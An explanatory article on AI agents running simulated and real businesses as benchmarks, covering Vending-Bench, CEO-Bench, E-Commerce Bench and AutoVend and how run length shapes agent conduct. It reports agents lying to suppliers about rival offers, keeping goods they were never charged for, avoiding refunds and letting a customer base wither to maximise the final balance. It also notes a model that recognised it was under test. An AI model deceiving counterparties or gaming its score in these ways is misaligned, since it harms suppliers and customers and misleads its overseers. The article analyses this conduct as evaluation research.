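# AI agents running businesses as an evaluation, and how the length of the period changes what they do

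## What it means to test an AI agent by giving it a business

In a business-operation evaluation, an AI agent runs a simulated or real business for a set period, and testers judge it on the outcome, usually the money left in the account at the end. Researchers have published such tests since early 2025. They want to know whether an AI system can keep working on a task for a long time without help, and how it treats the people it deals with along the way.

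In *Vending-Bench 2*, for example, the agent starts with $500 and a vending machine on a street in San Francisco. The test comes from Andon Labs, a company that builds such tests and also hands real shops over to AI agents. The agent has to find wholesalers, negotiate prices, order stock, wait for the delivery and fill the machine, and the spot costs $2 a day even if nothing sells. Its instructions include the words "judged solely on your bank account balance", and its score is the balance after a simulated year. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of about $15,500 over five runs.

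### Agents, harnesses and runs

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text that takes in text and produces more of it. The model handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. On its own, a model can write a good plan for running a vending machine but can't order stock. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which introduced the first version of the test, describes the simplest agent as a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as one for sending an email or setting a price. Software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model reads it and writes the next request without needing a person to decide what comes next.

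The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it as the system that enables a model to act as an agent, so a score in these tests always reflects the model and harness together. The harness also determines how much text the model can see at one time, which is called its context. In most of the first Vending-Bench experiments, the context was the last 30,000 tokens of the run, or roughly 20,000 English words. The agent could see anything older only if it had saved it in a notebook and later reopened the notebook.

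A run is one complete test, from the opening balance to when the testers read the account. Testers repeat runs because the same model with the same instructions can do well in one and go bankrupt in the next. The agent's counterparties are the people and firms it deals with, such as suppliers, customers and competitors. In a simulation, formulas and other language models stand in for them.

Backlund and Petersson set out to measure long-term coherence, an agent's ability to keep to a sensible course of action over a long run. They were puzzled that models with such good exam results had had so little effect on the economy. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated in 2024 that long-term coherence was what the models lacked, and Backlund and Petersson wanted a test that isolated it as far as possible.

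### Why a business

Backlund and Petersson chose a vending machine because every step in running one is easy, so if an agent fails, the explanation must be its ability to coordinate the steps rather than the difficulty of any one step. The steps depend on each other. Monday's price affects how fast the shelf empties, which affects when to reorder, and a late order means an empty shelf the next week. They found that failed runs usually began with a small mistake about a delivery. The agent treated an order as having arrived when it was still on its way, tried to stock the machine with the missing goods, and then went off on a tangent trying to fix a problem that a short wait would have solved.

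Feedback also comes late. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated software company for 500 days. The paper contrasts this with more familiar tests, in which an agent fixes a bug or completes a task on a website. In those tests the agent has a clear goal, works for a short time and soon finds out how it did. In the simulated company, research takes days to weeks, revenue arrives on billing cycles, and neglected customers take some time to cancel. By then the agent has made many other decisions and has to work out which of them caused the problem.

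Running a business also produces a score, the bank balance, which needs no panel of graders and has no obvious ceiling. The score bears on economic usefulness and safety, which people outside the field care about. Anthropic, explaining why it let a model run a small shop, argued that the economic usefulness of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without a human stepping in. Backlund and Petersson add that many scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous require it to acquire money, so this ability is worth watching for its own sake. They admit that a public test of the ability might help developers improve it.

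The clearest difference from ordinary tests is the number of turns, where a turn is roughly one action by the agent and the reply it gets. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk that shares the paper's title, Petersson (2026) showed a chart with about 10 turns for some tests of tool use and customer service, 30 for tests of operating a computer or searching the web, and 75 for typical programming tasks. Vending-Bench 2 had 2,000, and the longest of the other tests had 175. Petersson warned that Claude had generated the chart and that he had not looked at every benchmark, so the exact figures are only modestly reliable. Andon Labs separately gives 3,000 to 6,000 messages for a full run, which fits the chart if a turn is one message out and one back. These uncertainties are too small to account for a gap of ten times or more.

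Business tests differ from other long tests in more than the number of turns. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) has 138 tasks grouped into 32 scenarios, and a scenario takes an average of 90 tool calls, a million tokens and some hours of running time, but each task has its own request and its own product to hand in. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of 20 vending machines over 180 days, makes a more useful distinction between most long tests, which lengthen the work toward a goal, and business tests, which fix a span of time in which costs mount up and conditions change whether or not the agent acts. If an agent running a shop stalls for a week, the shop still pays seven days' rent and some of its stock expires, whereas a programming agent that stalls has usually lost only time.

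Chen and colleagues object that running a vending machine, unlike real management, involves a narrow set of decisions in a largely stable world. This seems right, but the narrowness also allowed Backlund and Petersson to attribute a failure to a lack of coherence. When an agent must also search databases, forecast cancellations and respond to competitors, a low balance has many more possible causes.

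### What "long" can mean

Researchers call nearly all of these tests "long-horizon", and the word covers several quantities that need not move together.

The length of a run can be measured in simulated days on the business's calendar, in real hours, in turns, which count the agent's actions, or in tokens, which count the text the model processes. In the first Vending-Bench, each tool use moved the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and a run stopped after 2,000 messages rather than on a set date. Most runs took five to ten real hours and about 25 million tokens. The number of simulated days depended on the agent. OpenAI's o3-mini reached day 222, while one run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended after about 18 days. Vending-Bench 2 instead fixes the calendar at one year and lets the number of messages vary.

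The stated period is how long the agent is told it will run the business, and the actual period is how long the run lasts, in simulated or real days. The two are usually the same, but an agent told it has a year may go bankrupt after a few months. The distinction matters because an agent can plan only around the stated period. For example, it can't sell off its stock ahead of a closing date it hasn't been told about.

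A run can easily be long in one of these senses and short in another. The experiment in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* gave an agent a live iPhone app, a bank account and 24 hours. One day is a very short time in the life of a company. Yet in that day the agent made 1,129 tool calls and the model took in 320.7 million tokens, about thirteen times the total for a typical run of the first Vending-Bench, which could cover months of trading. (Much of that is the same text over and over, since a harness normally sends the context to the model afresh at each step, and the two groups may not count tokens in quite the same way.)

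The length of a business test is most likely to be confused with the task time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them so that it can work out how long each takes. It then runs the agent on every task six times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, that was around 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

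None of this measures how long an agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in well under two hours. METR also doesn't add small jobs together. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

A year of vending fits awkwardly into that scheme. Nobody could split the days among 365 people who never spoke to one another, because the stock on day 40 depends on what somebody ordered on day 35, yet no single day is hard. Backlund and Petersson had one person play the first Vending-Bench for five hours without preparation, and that person reached day 67. At that pace a full year would take about 27 hours, or three to four working days, though this is a rough estimate from a single player who was still learning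 the rules. Twenty-seven hours is also above the 16-hour point beyond which METR considers its own measurements unreliable. An agent with a two-hour time horizon may therefore be able to run a shop for longer than two hours, and doing well over a simulated year does not show that an agent has a time horizon of a year.

### From February 2025 to December 2026

The first Vending-Bench, a simulation, appeared in February 2025. Within months, Anthropic had its model running a small real shop. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven physical vending machines managed by AI agents, all in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Vending-Bench 2 followed in November 2025.

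University and company researchers built most of their simulators in 2026. RetailBench, which simulates a supermarket, came out in March, CEO-Bench in June, and MerchantBench, which simulates an online store, in July. E-Commerce Bench and Business Arena followed in August. *CEO Arena* (2026), in which several companies compete in one market for 500 simulated days, came out in September, and AutoVend and StoreBench followed in October.

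Short contests with real money began to appear alongside them as tests. Bottleneck Labs ran a 24-hour experiment in July 2026, then gave seven models 72 hours each in September for *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). In the latest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, the businesses launched on November 30, and Andon Labs published the results on December 5.

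The simulated businesses with a known calendar run for half a year or more, while the contests with real money lasted one to four days. The two also differ in nearly everything else, so comparing an agent's conduct across them can't isolate the effect of length. Yet length should still matter. An agent with three days to trade has no use for a supplier who delivers on the fourth, and it will be gone before most of the complaints come in. With a quarter, about 90 days, it can wait for the delivery and will still be there to answer the complaints. Does an agent with three days in fact act differently from one with a quarter? If so, is that sound planning, or a sign that its good conduct lasts only as long as it expects to be in business?

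## How a simulated business is built

How much difference a longer period should make depends partly on the rules of the market in which the agent trades. These rules determine how long a delivery takes, when customers pay and whether anyone remembers how the agent treated them.

### A day at the vending machine

Andon Labs' instructions for Vending-Bench 2 give the agent a name, Charles Paxton, and a job with a company called Vendings and Stuff, which will offer it no help. The agent starts with $500 and has a storage space on Mission Street and a vending machine on Bay Street.

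Each day begins with a notice of what the machine sold and whether any e-mail has come in. An agent that needs stock searches the internet for wholesalers and e-mails them to ask what they sell and at what price. The inbox refreshes only at night, so even a simple question takes a day to answer. The agent then orders by e-mail, and the goods reach the storage space some days later. Customers can't buy them until the agent moves them to the machine, which in the first version had twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones. The agent also sets the prices. Card payments reach the account within a day, but cash stays in the machine until the agent collects it.

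When the agent moves on to the next day, the simulator calculates the sales. In the first version, as Backlund and Petersson describe it, the language model GPT-4o chose three numbers for each product: a reference price, the expected sales at that price, and the price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales fall as the price rises. The simulator adjusts the expected sales for the agent's price, then multiplies them by factors for the weekday, the month and the weather. Another factor raises sales if the machine offers a good variety of products and lowers them if it offers too many. The simulator then adds random noise, rounds the result and caps it at the number of items in the machine.

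Suppose, with invented numbers, that a can of soda has a reference price of $2, expected sales of six a day and an elasticity of 1.6, so that each 1% increase in price reduces sales by 1.6%. An agent that charges $2.50, which is 25% more, loses 40% of those sales, leaving 3.6 cans a day. A sunny Saturday in June might multiply that by 1.5, to 5.4, so the machine sells five cans. At $2 it would have sold nine. The agent sees only that five cans were sold, and has to estimate the effect of the price from many such days.

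Andon Labs ends the run early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten consecutive days. An agent that did nothing could pay the fee for 250 days from its opening $500, and the run would end on its eleventh missed payment. Over a full year the fee comes to $730, more than the opening balance, so the agent has to sell something to survive. Over 90 days the fee comes to $180, so an agent could survive by doing nothing, though it would earn nothing.

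Andon Labs used its experience with real vending machines to make the second version of the simulation messier. Some suppliers now try to exploit the agent, either by quoting unreasonable prices or by bait and switch, where they offer one deal and then substitute a worse one. Even honest suppliers bargain hard. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can write at any time to demand a refund. The second version also gives the agent better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

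These additions make the balance a measure of commercial skill as well as coherence. Every step in the first version was easy, but in the second a perfectly coherent agent can do badly by paying too much for its stock. According to Andon Labs, the best models use tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by looking for better suppliers. The refund demands also add a temptation, because any refund the agent avoids paying stays in the balance Andon Labs uses to judge it.

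### A software company in one equation

Chen and colleagues wanted a business with many more decisions that affect one another. Their fictional company, NovaMind, sells software by subscription. The agent starts its 500 days with $1 million and no customers, and it goes bankrupt as soon as its cash falls below zero. The simulation moves forward a week at a time, and the agent can do as much as it likes within each week. The agent writes Python programs to use its 34 tools, which do jobs such as setting prices, buying advertisements, starting research projects and negotiating with large customers. A database of 19 tables holds the company's records, including its subscriptions, payments, support tickets and social media feed.

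The customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a maximum price they will pay and a minimum quality they will accept at any given price. They subscribe if the product is good enough for its price, reconsider whenever a bill is due, and cancel if none of the company's plans is still good enough. Quality is a single number, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to evaluate an agent's ideas for changing the product.

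All of this feeds into one sum, which the simulator works out every day. In simplified form it is:

*cash tomorrow = cash today + subscriptions + in-app ads − capacity − computing − operations − development − acquisition − research*

The table defines each term and shows example amounts for one day. The amounts are invented round numbers for a company with 9,000 subscribers who each pay $25 every 30 days, so about 300 pay on any one day.

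| Term | What it covers | Invented amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cash today | Money in the account at the start of the day | $800,000 |
| Subscriptions | Payments from customers whose bill falls due that day | + $7,500 |
| In-app ads | Income from showing advertisements inside the product | + $200 |
| Capacity | Fixed cost of the servers the company has reserved | − $500 |
| Computing | Costs that rise with how much customers use the product | − $700 |
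| Operations | Customer support and keeping the service running | − $500 |
| Development | Everyday work on the product, for all customers or for one group | − $6,000 |
| Acquisition | Advertising and other charges for winning new customers | − $1,000 |
| Research | Market research and larger product research projects paid for that day | − $2,000 |
| Cash tomorrow | The sum of the lines above | $797,000 |

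The company loses $3,000 that day, which could be the result of good or bad management. It pays all its costs immediately, but the $9,000 it spends on development, acquisition and research can bring in money only later, through a better product and more customers. If the agent stopped all three, the company would make a profit of $6,000 that day but would probably lose customers over the following months as competitors improved.

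A good strategy can therefore lose money at first. In the best run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the balance fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 and ended at $12.6 million. If the test had stopped on day 30, the same decisions would have produced a loss of about $374,000.

### Hidden information, delay and change

The agent in CEO-Bench can see only what a real manager could plausibly see. It can count cancellations, but it can't look up how satisfied the remaining customers are, how much they would pay or when a competitor will launch something better. Complaints on social media help, but they aren't a representative sample because unhappy customers and large accounts are more likely to post.

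*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent use working time to get information. The agent starts with 100,000 yuan and runs up to four online stores for a simulated year, in a market based on data from Taobao and Tmall, two Chinese shopping platforms owned by Alibaba. Each working day has 600 minutes, and every tool except the one that ends the day uses some of them. Checking the bank balance, the warehouse and one store takes 30 minutes, so an agent that does this every morning spends more than 18 working days a year on it.

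The agent cannot look up some facts, such as how customers respond to a product's price, and has to infer them from sales. Each day's sales of a product give it one observation, which is also affected by weekends, storms and the other goods in the store. An agent that runs the store for a quarter gets 90 of these observations instead of the three it would get in three days, so it has more reason to experiment and more time to use what it learns.

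Hiding information from the agent makes it harder for the tester to tell whether a poor result came from bad reasoning or misleading evidence. It also works only if the agent can't infer the information from other details. Fan and colleagues report that their suppliers' e-mail addresses contain an identifying number, and that in every product category the honest suppliers have lower numbers than the fraudulent ones. An agent that noticed this pattern could have screened out the fraudulent suppliers without sending any messages. Apparently none did, because every model contacted fraudulent suppliers roughly in proportion to their share of the list.

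These markets impose several kinds of delay. In CEO-Bench, research projects take an unpredictable time to finish and bring unpredictable improvements, large customers take a while to answer offers, and economic figures come out late. In E-Commerce Bench, the agent pays for stock immediately, but the platform holds the money from a sale for nine days after shipping, and the agent must then remember to withdraw it. An agent can therefore go bankrupt even if it sells everything at a profit. In an example from Fan and colleagues, an order for 40 units cost 2,447 yuan and returned its first cash on day 16.

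Because effects are delayed, some arrive after the end date and can't change the score. If an action takes *d* days to pay off and the run lasts *T* days, an agent judged only on its final balance gains nothing by taking that action after day *T* − *d*. In CEO-Bench, a research project that starts on day 490 and would finish on day 505, after the run ends, uses up money without adding any to the final balance. Harm can also arrive too late to count. An agent that stops paying for customer support in the last week saves the money, and the run ends before most of the neglected customers reach their next bill and cancel.

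The same rule makes an early investment worth less in a short run, because winning a customer costs just as much but the customer pays far fewer bills. When Chen and colleagues estimated the most NovaMind could earn, they counted 16 billing days, from day 30 to day 480. On that schedule, a 90-day run would have three billing days, and a 50-day run, a length they also tried, would have one.

A careful designer can reduce the problem at the end date without removing it. When the year in E-Commerce Bench ends, the simulator cancels any orders the agent hasn't shipped, deducts refunds for returns still in transit, and then pays out the money the platform was holding. An agent therefore can't raise its score by selling defective goods in the last week and closing before they come back. But the final total leaves out the value of unsold stock and a store's good reputation, so an agent that cares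 only about its score has less reason to maintain either as December goes on.

Delayed effects also make testing expensive, because a run has to last long enough for them to appear. Claude Opus 4.8's best run of CEO-Bench cost $348 in model fees. To keep runs affordable, Chen and colleagues limited what the agent could do and left out compliance, security and raising money from investors. As a result, the agent never has to choose between making a profit and obeying a regulation.

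The market also changes during a run. In CEO-Bench, the economy goes through cycles, customers' tastes drift, and competitors raise the quality that customers expect. Some of the competitors' launches are random, but others depend on what the agent has done. Competitors copy a large part of any improvement the agent makes for all customers, but improvements aimed at a single group are harder to copy. When Chen and colleagues removed competition, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model they tried this with.

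Fan and colleagues instead used a fixed calendar of ten events and eight sales promotions. A winter storm in January, for example, doubles demand for food and cuts demand for sports goods by 80%. The promotions have invented names so that a model can't recognise China's largest shopping festival and set its prices from memory.

With a calendar like this, the result depends on when the period falls as well as how long it is. The first 90 days of the year contain the storm, a factory fire and three promotions. The last 90 contain the year's biggest promotion, which can multiply demand by as much as 3.5, and nine of the twelve types of store have their best month in November. A tester comparing a quarter with a year would therefore have to try several starting dates.

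### Suppliers run by a model and suppliers run by rules

In all three simulations, formulas determine whether customers buy. Suppliers are harder to simulate because the agent can send them any message in ordinary language.

In the first Vending-Bench, a language model played the suppliers. If the agent e-mailed a wholesaler at a real address, the simulator looked up what that company sold, and GPT-4o wrote a reply based on the results and the agent's request. Such a supplier can answer an unexpected question, haggle, and respond to a threat or a plea. This suits Andon Labs, which wants to see whether agents misbehave without being told to. Petersson, for instance, described an agent that falsely claimed to have a cheaper offer from a rival supplier, a lie that can help the agent only if the supplier can react to it.

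Chen and colleagues object that a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. For example, an agent with one vending machine might promise to buy 10,000 cans a month if the supplier halves its price today. A real wholesaler would probably ask for a contract, or give the discount once the orders had started to come in. A language model may agree at once, and the agent's balance then rises because of a promise it will never keep. A run of a few days ends before the promise comes due, while a year-long run at least leaves time for the supplier to notice, provided the model playing it can see the earlier e-mails.

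Fan and colleagues object that prices set by a language model vary from run to run, so two agents may not face the same market. They also object that a persuasive enough agent could talk a supplier into selling below its own minimum price, in which case the test would measure skill at manipulating language models.

CEO-Bench avoids most of this by limiting how much the agent's wording can affect the results. When the agent negotiates with a large customer, the simulator calculates the highest price the customer would accept for the quality on offer. The customer's counter-offers start below that price and move towards it each round, and the agent's arguments cannot change the limit. Social media posts are an exception. The simulator scores each post on how each group of customers reacts to it, so the wording does affect how many new customers arrive, within fixed bounds.

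In Fan and colleagues' simulated market, suppliers still negotiate in conversation, but a set of formulas makes their decisions. The market has 576 suppliers, of which 152 are fraudulent. The formulas, called the negotiation kernel, determine every price, concession and refusal, and a language model then puts the decision into words. They use the lowest price the supplier will accept, its urgency and temperament, the number of rounds so far and the agent's previous offers. An agent that raises its offers quickly meets firmer resistance, as people do when they bargain with each other. If the language model states the wrong price, the simulator blocks the deal at that price. The price levels come from an analysis of the platform's records, while the bargaining rules come from earlier research on negotiation, so the suppliers' prices are better grounded in real data than their behaviour is.

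Comparisons between agents are fairer because customers and prices follow the same rules in every run, so a difference in results comes mostly from what the agents did. Some noise remains because Fan and colleagues needed a language model to make the fraudulent suppliers convincing. Some of these suppliers invent a deadline or promise a discount that never arrives, and the agent can detect the scam only from what they write. Their wording changes from run to run, which may change the agent's chance of spotting the fraud. The agent can discover other frauds only after it has paid, when a delivery contains 60% to 70% of the goods or an unusual number of customers return what they bought.

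The scripted suppliers set prices with formulas that have no term for the size of an order, past business or promises of more. On day 83 of one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to buy 50 units of a health product from a supplier called Ridge Express, which had sold it the previous lot for 103.11 yuan a unit. The agent stressed that this was a repeat order and mentioned its "ongoing rolling demand". Ridge Express replied that it valued "our ongoing partnership", but the agent ended up paying 116.74 yuan a unit. Although the supplier's language model can see past deals and refer to them, each new negotiation starts from the same minimum price.

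Scripted suppliers ignore all promises, including sincere ones, so an agent can't gain anything by making empty ones. Real wholesalers often give discounts on large orders, look after their regular customers and stop dealing with people who let them down. In E-Commerce Bench, neither reliability nor lying affects the terms an agent gets.

Businesses ordinarily have a commercial reason to be honest because they will still be dealing with the same people next month. In E-Commerce Bench, that reason applies to customers, because returns and cancelled orders damage a store's reputation and so reduce its sales. It doesn't apply to suppliers, so an agent with a year ahead of it has no more to gain from being honest with them than an agent with a day. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to find out how the length of the period affects an agent's conduct. Using a model to play the suppliers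 could give the agent a reason to be honest with them, but only if the model has a record of the agent's promises and treats the agent less favorably when the promised orders don't come.

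## How the result is scored and what it is compared with

Andon Labs warns the agent in Vending-Bench 2 that "unrealized potential profits do not count towards your balance", so unsold stock at the end of the year adds nothing to its score.

### What the final balance leaves out

Backlund and Petersson scored the first Vending-Bench by net worth instead. They added up the money in the account, any cash still in the machine, and the unsold stock at the price the agent had paid for it. The two scores can rank the same agents differently, as in this invented example:

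| On the last day | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the account | $3,000 | $2,800 |
| Cash still in the machine | $0 | $50 |
| Unsold stock at purchase price | $100 | $400 |
| Net worth | $3,100 | $3,250 |

Agent A has the higher final balance, and agent B has the higher net worth. If the owner closes the business the next morning, A did better, because it stopped ordering in time. If the business stays open, B is probably in the better position, because it has full shelves and only slightly less cash. But the net worth figure assumes the stock is worth what the agent paid for it. If half of B's stock can't be sold, its net worth drops to $3,050 and A is ahead on both scores.

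The choice between final balance and net worth matters most in a short run. If an agent spends $400 of its $500 on stock and the run ends before the delivery comes, its final balance is $100 and its net worth is $500. After a year of good trading, the same $400 would be a few per cent of its net worth.

The balance doesn't include customers either. In the best CEO-Bench run by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the company finished with $11.3 million and no subscribers. Chen and colleagues found that the agent had gradually let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420. Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million and kept a smaller group of customers into the final week. The scores are only 12% apart, even though only Claude Fable 5 left behind a working company.

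The balance also includes money the agent made by damaging relationships. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it was never charged for, and its average balance was the second highest recorded up to then.

Andon Labs also calculates the fees for running the model over a simulated year, which were $104 for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's average balance was $1,087 higher than GPT-6 Sol's, but subtracting the fees reduces its lead to $381. The fees are probably on the high side, since they don't include the discounts that providers give for text a model has already processed.

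The subtraction may also count some of the cost twice. According to the web summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent's instructions mention a charge of $100 per million output tokens. If the simulator deducts that charge from the account, the balance already penalises a model for writing a lot. The balance still wouldn't reflect the model's actual cost, because the rate is the same for cheap and expensive models.

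### The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a balance of $16,484 for its Gemini 4 Carbon, about $970 more than that of the former leader, GPT-6 Astra. The table combines that announcement with Andon Labs' figures from September and a score for Claude Fable 5.2 from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

| Model | Average final balance | Published ± figure |
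|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $13,718 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |

Four models missing from the table must also have scored above $9,628, because 新智元 placed Fable 5.2 twelfth on November 15. The leaderboard averages five runs per model, although Andon Labs ran GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 six times each.

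Andon Labs doesn't define the ± figure on the leaderboard. It could be the standard deviation, which measures how far single runs typically fall from the average, or the standard error, which measures how far the average is likely to be from the average of a very large number of runs. With five runs, the standard deviation is about 2.2 times the standard error. The error bars in Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a test of drawing floor plans from photographs, are standard errors, which is weak evidence that the ± figure is one too.

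How much the ranking means depends on whether the ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors. Astra's average is $4,333 above that of Claude Opus 5. If the figures are standard deviations, the gap is about four times the standard error of the difference, and luck is an unlikely explanation. If they are standard errors, the gap is only 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, and luck is harder to rule out. The $245 between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 means very little in either case. Carbon's lead over Astra is also uncertain, since it is smaller than Astra's ± figure.

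The leaderboard can show a geometric mean instead of the ordinary average, which penalises inconsistency. An agent that makes $18,000 in one run and $2,000 in another has an ordinary average of $10,000 but a geometric mean of $6,000.

A low balance can have several causes, and the balance alone doesn't show which ones applied. According to Andon Labs' account, relayed by 新智元, Fable 5.2 knew it was in a test and remembered parts of the published paper. It suspected that its suppliers and customers were traps, and its orders were too small to get wholesale prices. It also bargained poorly and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of the result.

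Carbon's $16,484 is about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could make in the year, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited by the research group Epoch AI. Andon Labs did not measure this figure but calculated it by assuming that a good player would sell the most profitable product the models had found, bargain suppliers down to half price, and spend the first 60 days working out how best to fill the machine. Under these assumptions, the player would make about $206 a day for the rest of the year.

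Epoch AI concludes that the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. This seems too strong, because the $63,000 estimate does not depend on any person having earned that much. It makes the large assumption that every supplier's price can be halved, and it leaves out mistakes a person might make. The estimate is better evidence that much more money can be made in the simulated market than that people would make it.

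### Best runs and bankruptcies in CEO-Bench

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, starting every run with $1 million, and ranked the models by their best run. If a model avoided bankruptcy at least once, its best run is the one that ended with the most cash. The table shows the top three models, two weaker ones, and the two figures that Chen and colleagues used for comparison.

| Agent or comparison | Cash in best run | Bankruptcies | Mean days survived, out of 500 |
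|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 36 |
| Rule-based baseline | $15,756,408 | – | 500 |
| Estimated ceiling | $2,200,000,000 | – | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol's best run had nearly as much cash as Fable 5's, but its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. If those two count as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol's average is about $3.8 million. An investor who could fund only one company would care about the bankruptcies at least as much as the good run.

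Scoring agents by the best of three runs favours those that take large risks. If an agent has a two-in-three chance of going bankrupt in each run, the chance that it goes bankrupt in all three is (2/3)³, or about 30%. There is therefore about a 70% chance that its score comes from a run in which the company survived. An agent that earns a modest profit every time gains much less from this rule.

Ranking by survival would also be misleading, because a model can avoid bankruptcy and still lose most of its money. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but even their best runs lost more than 60% of the starting money. Only the top three models ever finished with more than they started with. Losing little can be enough to win. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Make Me a Million-Bench with no sales and an average loss of $89. Readers need to see both the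 amounts and the bankruptcies, which Chen and colleagues show by plotting all three runs for every model.

The bankruptcies also came late. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each failed once, at about day 385 and day 134 respectively, judging by their average survival times. None of the top three models' nine runs had failed by day 90, so a 90-day test would have recorded no bankruptcies for these models, assuming the agents made the same decisions with less time ahead.

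The rule-based baseline, a fixed program with no language model, beat every agent. It keeps prices, usage limits and the quality of the underlying AI model constant, spends its advertising and development money on a few groups of customers, and adjusts the number of servers to match recent use. Chen and colleagues tried many combinations of settings for this program and reported the best one.

Chen and colleagues estimated the $2.2 billion ceiling by adding up what all 26 customer groups could pay at the highest prices they would accept. They then subtracted the costs of winning and serving those customers, with an allowance for delays, cancellations and difficult negotiations. Fable 5's best run reached about 0.6% of the ceiling and the baseline about 0.7%. Chen and colleagues call the estimate loose, and it assumes a company that already knows which customers exist and what they will pay.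 The estimate supports their claim that agents have plenty of room to improve, but the 0.6% is not a percentage score for management quality.

### Twenty vending machines in AutoVend

The comparison is fairer when the baseline has to learn about its market as it goes. Shi and colleagues built such a baseline for AutoVend, which has 20 vending machines in factories, offices, homes, shops and a campus. The agent runs the business for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan and a choice of 1,372 products. Orders go to a shared warehouse, and sending someone to restock the machines costs 35 yuan per machine per day.

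Shi and colleagues score the agent on net assets, which are defined as

*net assets = cash + the sum, over all products, of unit cost × number of unexpired units*

The score includes stock on shelves, in the warehouse and on its way from the supplier. Buying stock therefore doesn't change the score that day, and the agent gains only by selling above cost. It loses money on rent, visits, fines and expired stock.

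The baseline uses standard methods of stock control and only the information an agent could see. It estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, weighs the profit lost on an empty shelf against the cost of storing or throwing away surplus goods, and restocks each site once a week. It also tests price changes and keeps products that sell.

| Agent | Average net assets (yuan) | Standard deviation (yuan) | Growth per dollar of model fees (yuan) |
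|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 34,090 | 1,117 |
| Rule-based baseline | 210,970 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 16,700 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 27,200 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 11,330 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 41,750 | 1,920 |

All 15 agent runs made a profit. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the baseline in all three of its runs, and none of the other 12 runs did, so a single disastrous run can't explain the other models' low averages.

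Dividing growth by model fees moves GPT-6.1 Sol from first to last among the agents and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash up to first. GPT-6.1 Sol's fees were about 80 times DeepSeek's, while its assets grew about 2.9 times as much.

An owner with 20 machines should still choose GPT-6.1 Sol. Its assets grew by about 269,000 yuan, and its growth per dollar implies fees of roughly $240 per run, or about 1,700 yuan at 7 yuan to the dollar, so subtracting the fees barely changes the result. Growth per dollar would matter more to someone with a fixed budget for model fees and hundreds of similar businesses to run, or in a market where the fees are large compared with the profits.

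Measurements of daily operations help explain the results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 threw away very little stock, but its machines spent a quarter of their days on site completely empty. DeepSeek kept its machines stocked but sometimes paid too much to do so. In one run, it paid 35 yuan to send someone to add four items to a campus machine a day after the previous visit. The machine had made 5.14 yuan of gross profit in between. GPT-6.1 Sol's prices were the furthest from the estimated best level, but it chose products well, kept its shelves 89% full on average, and made the most money.

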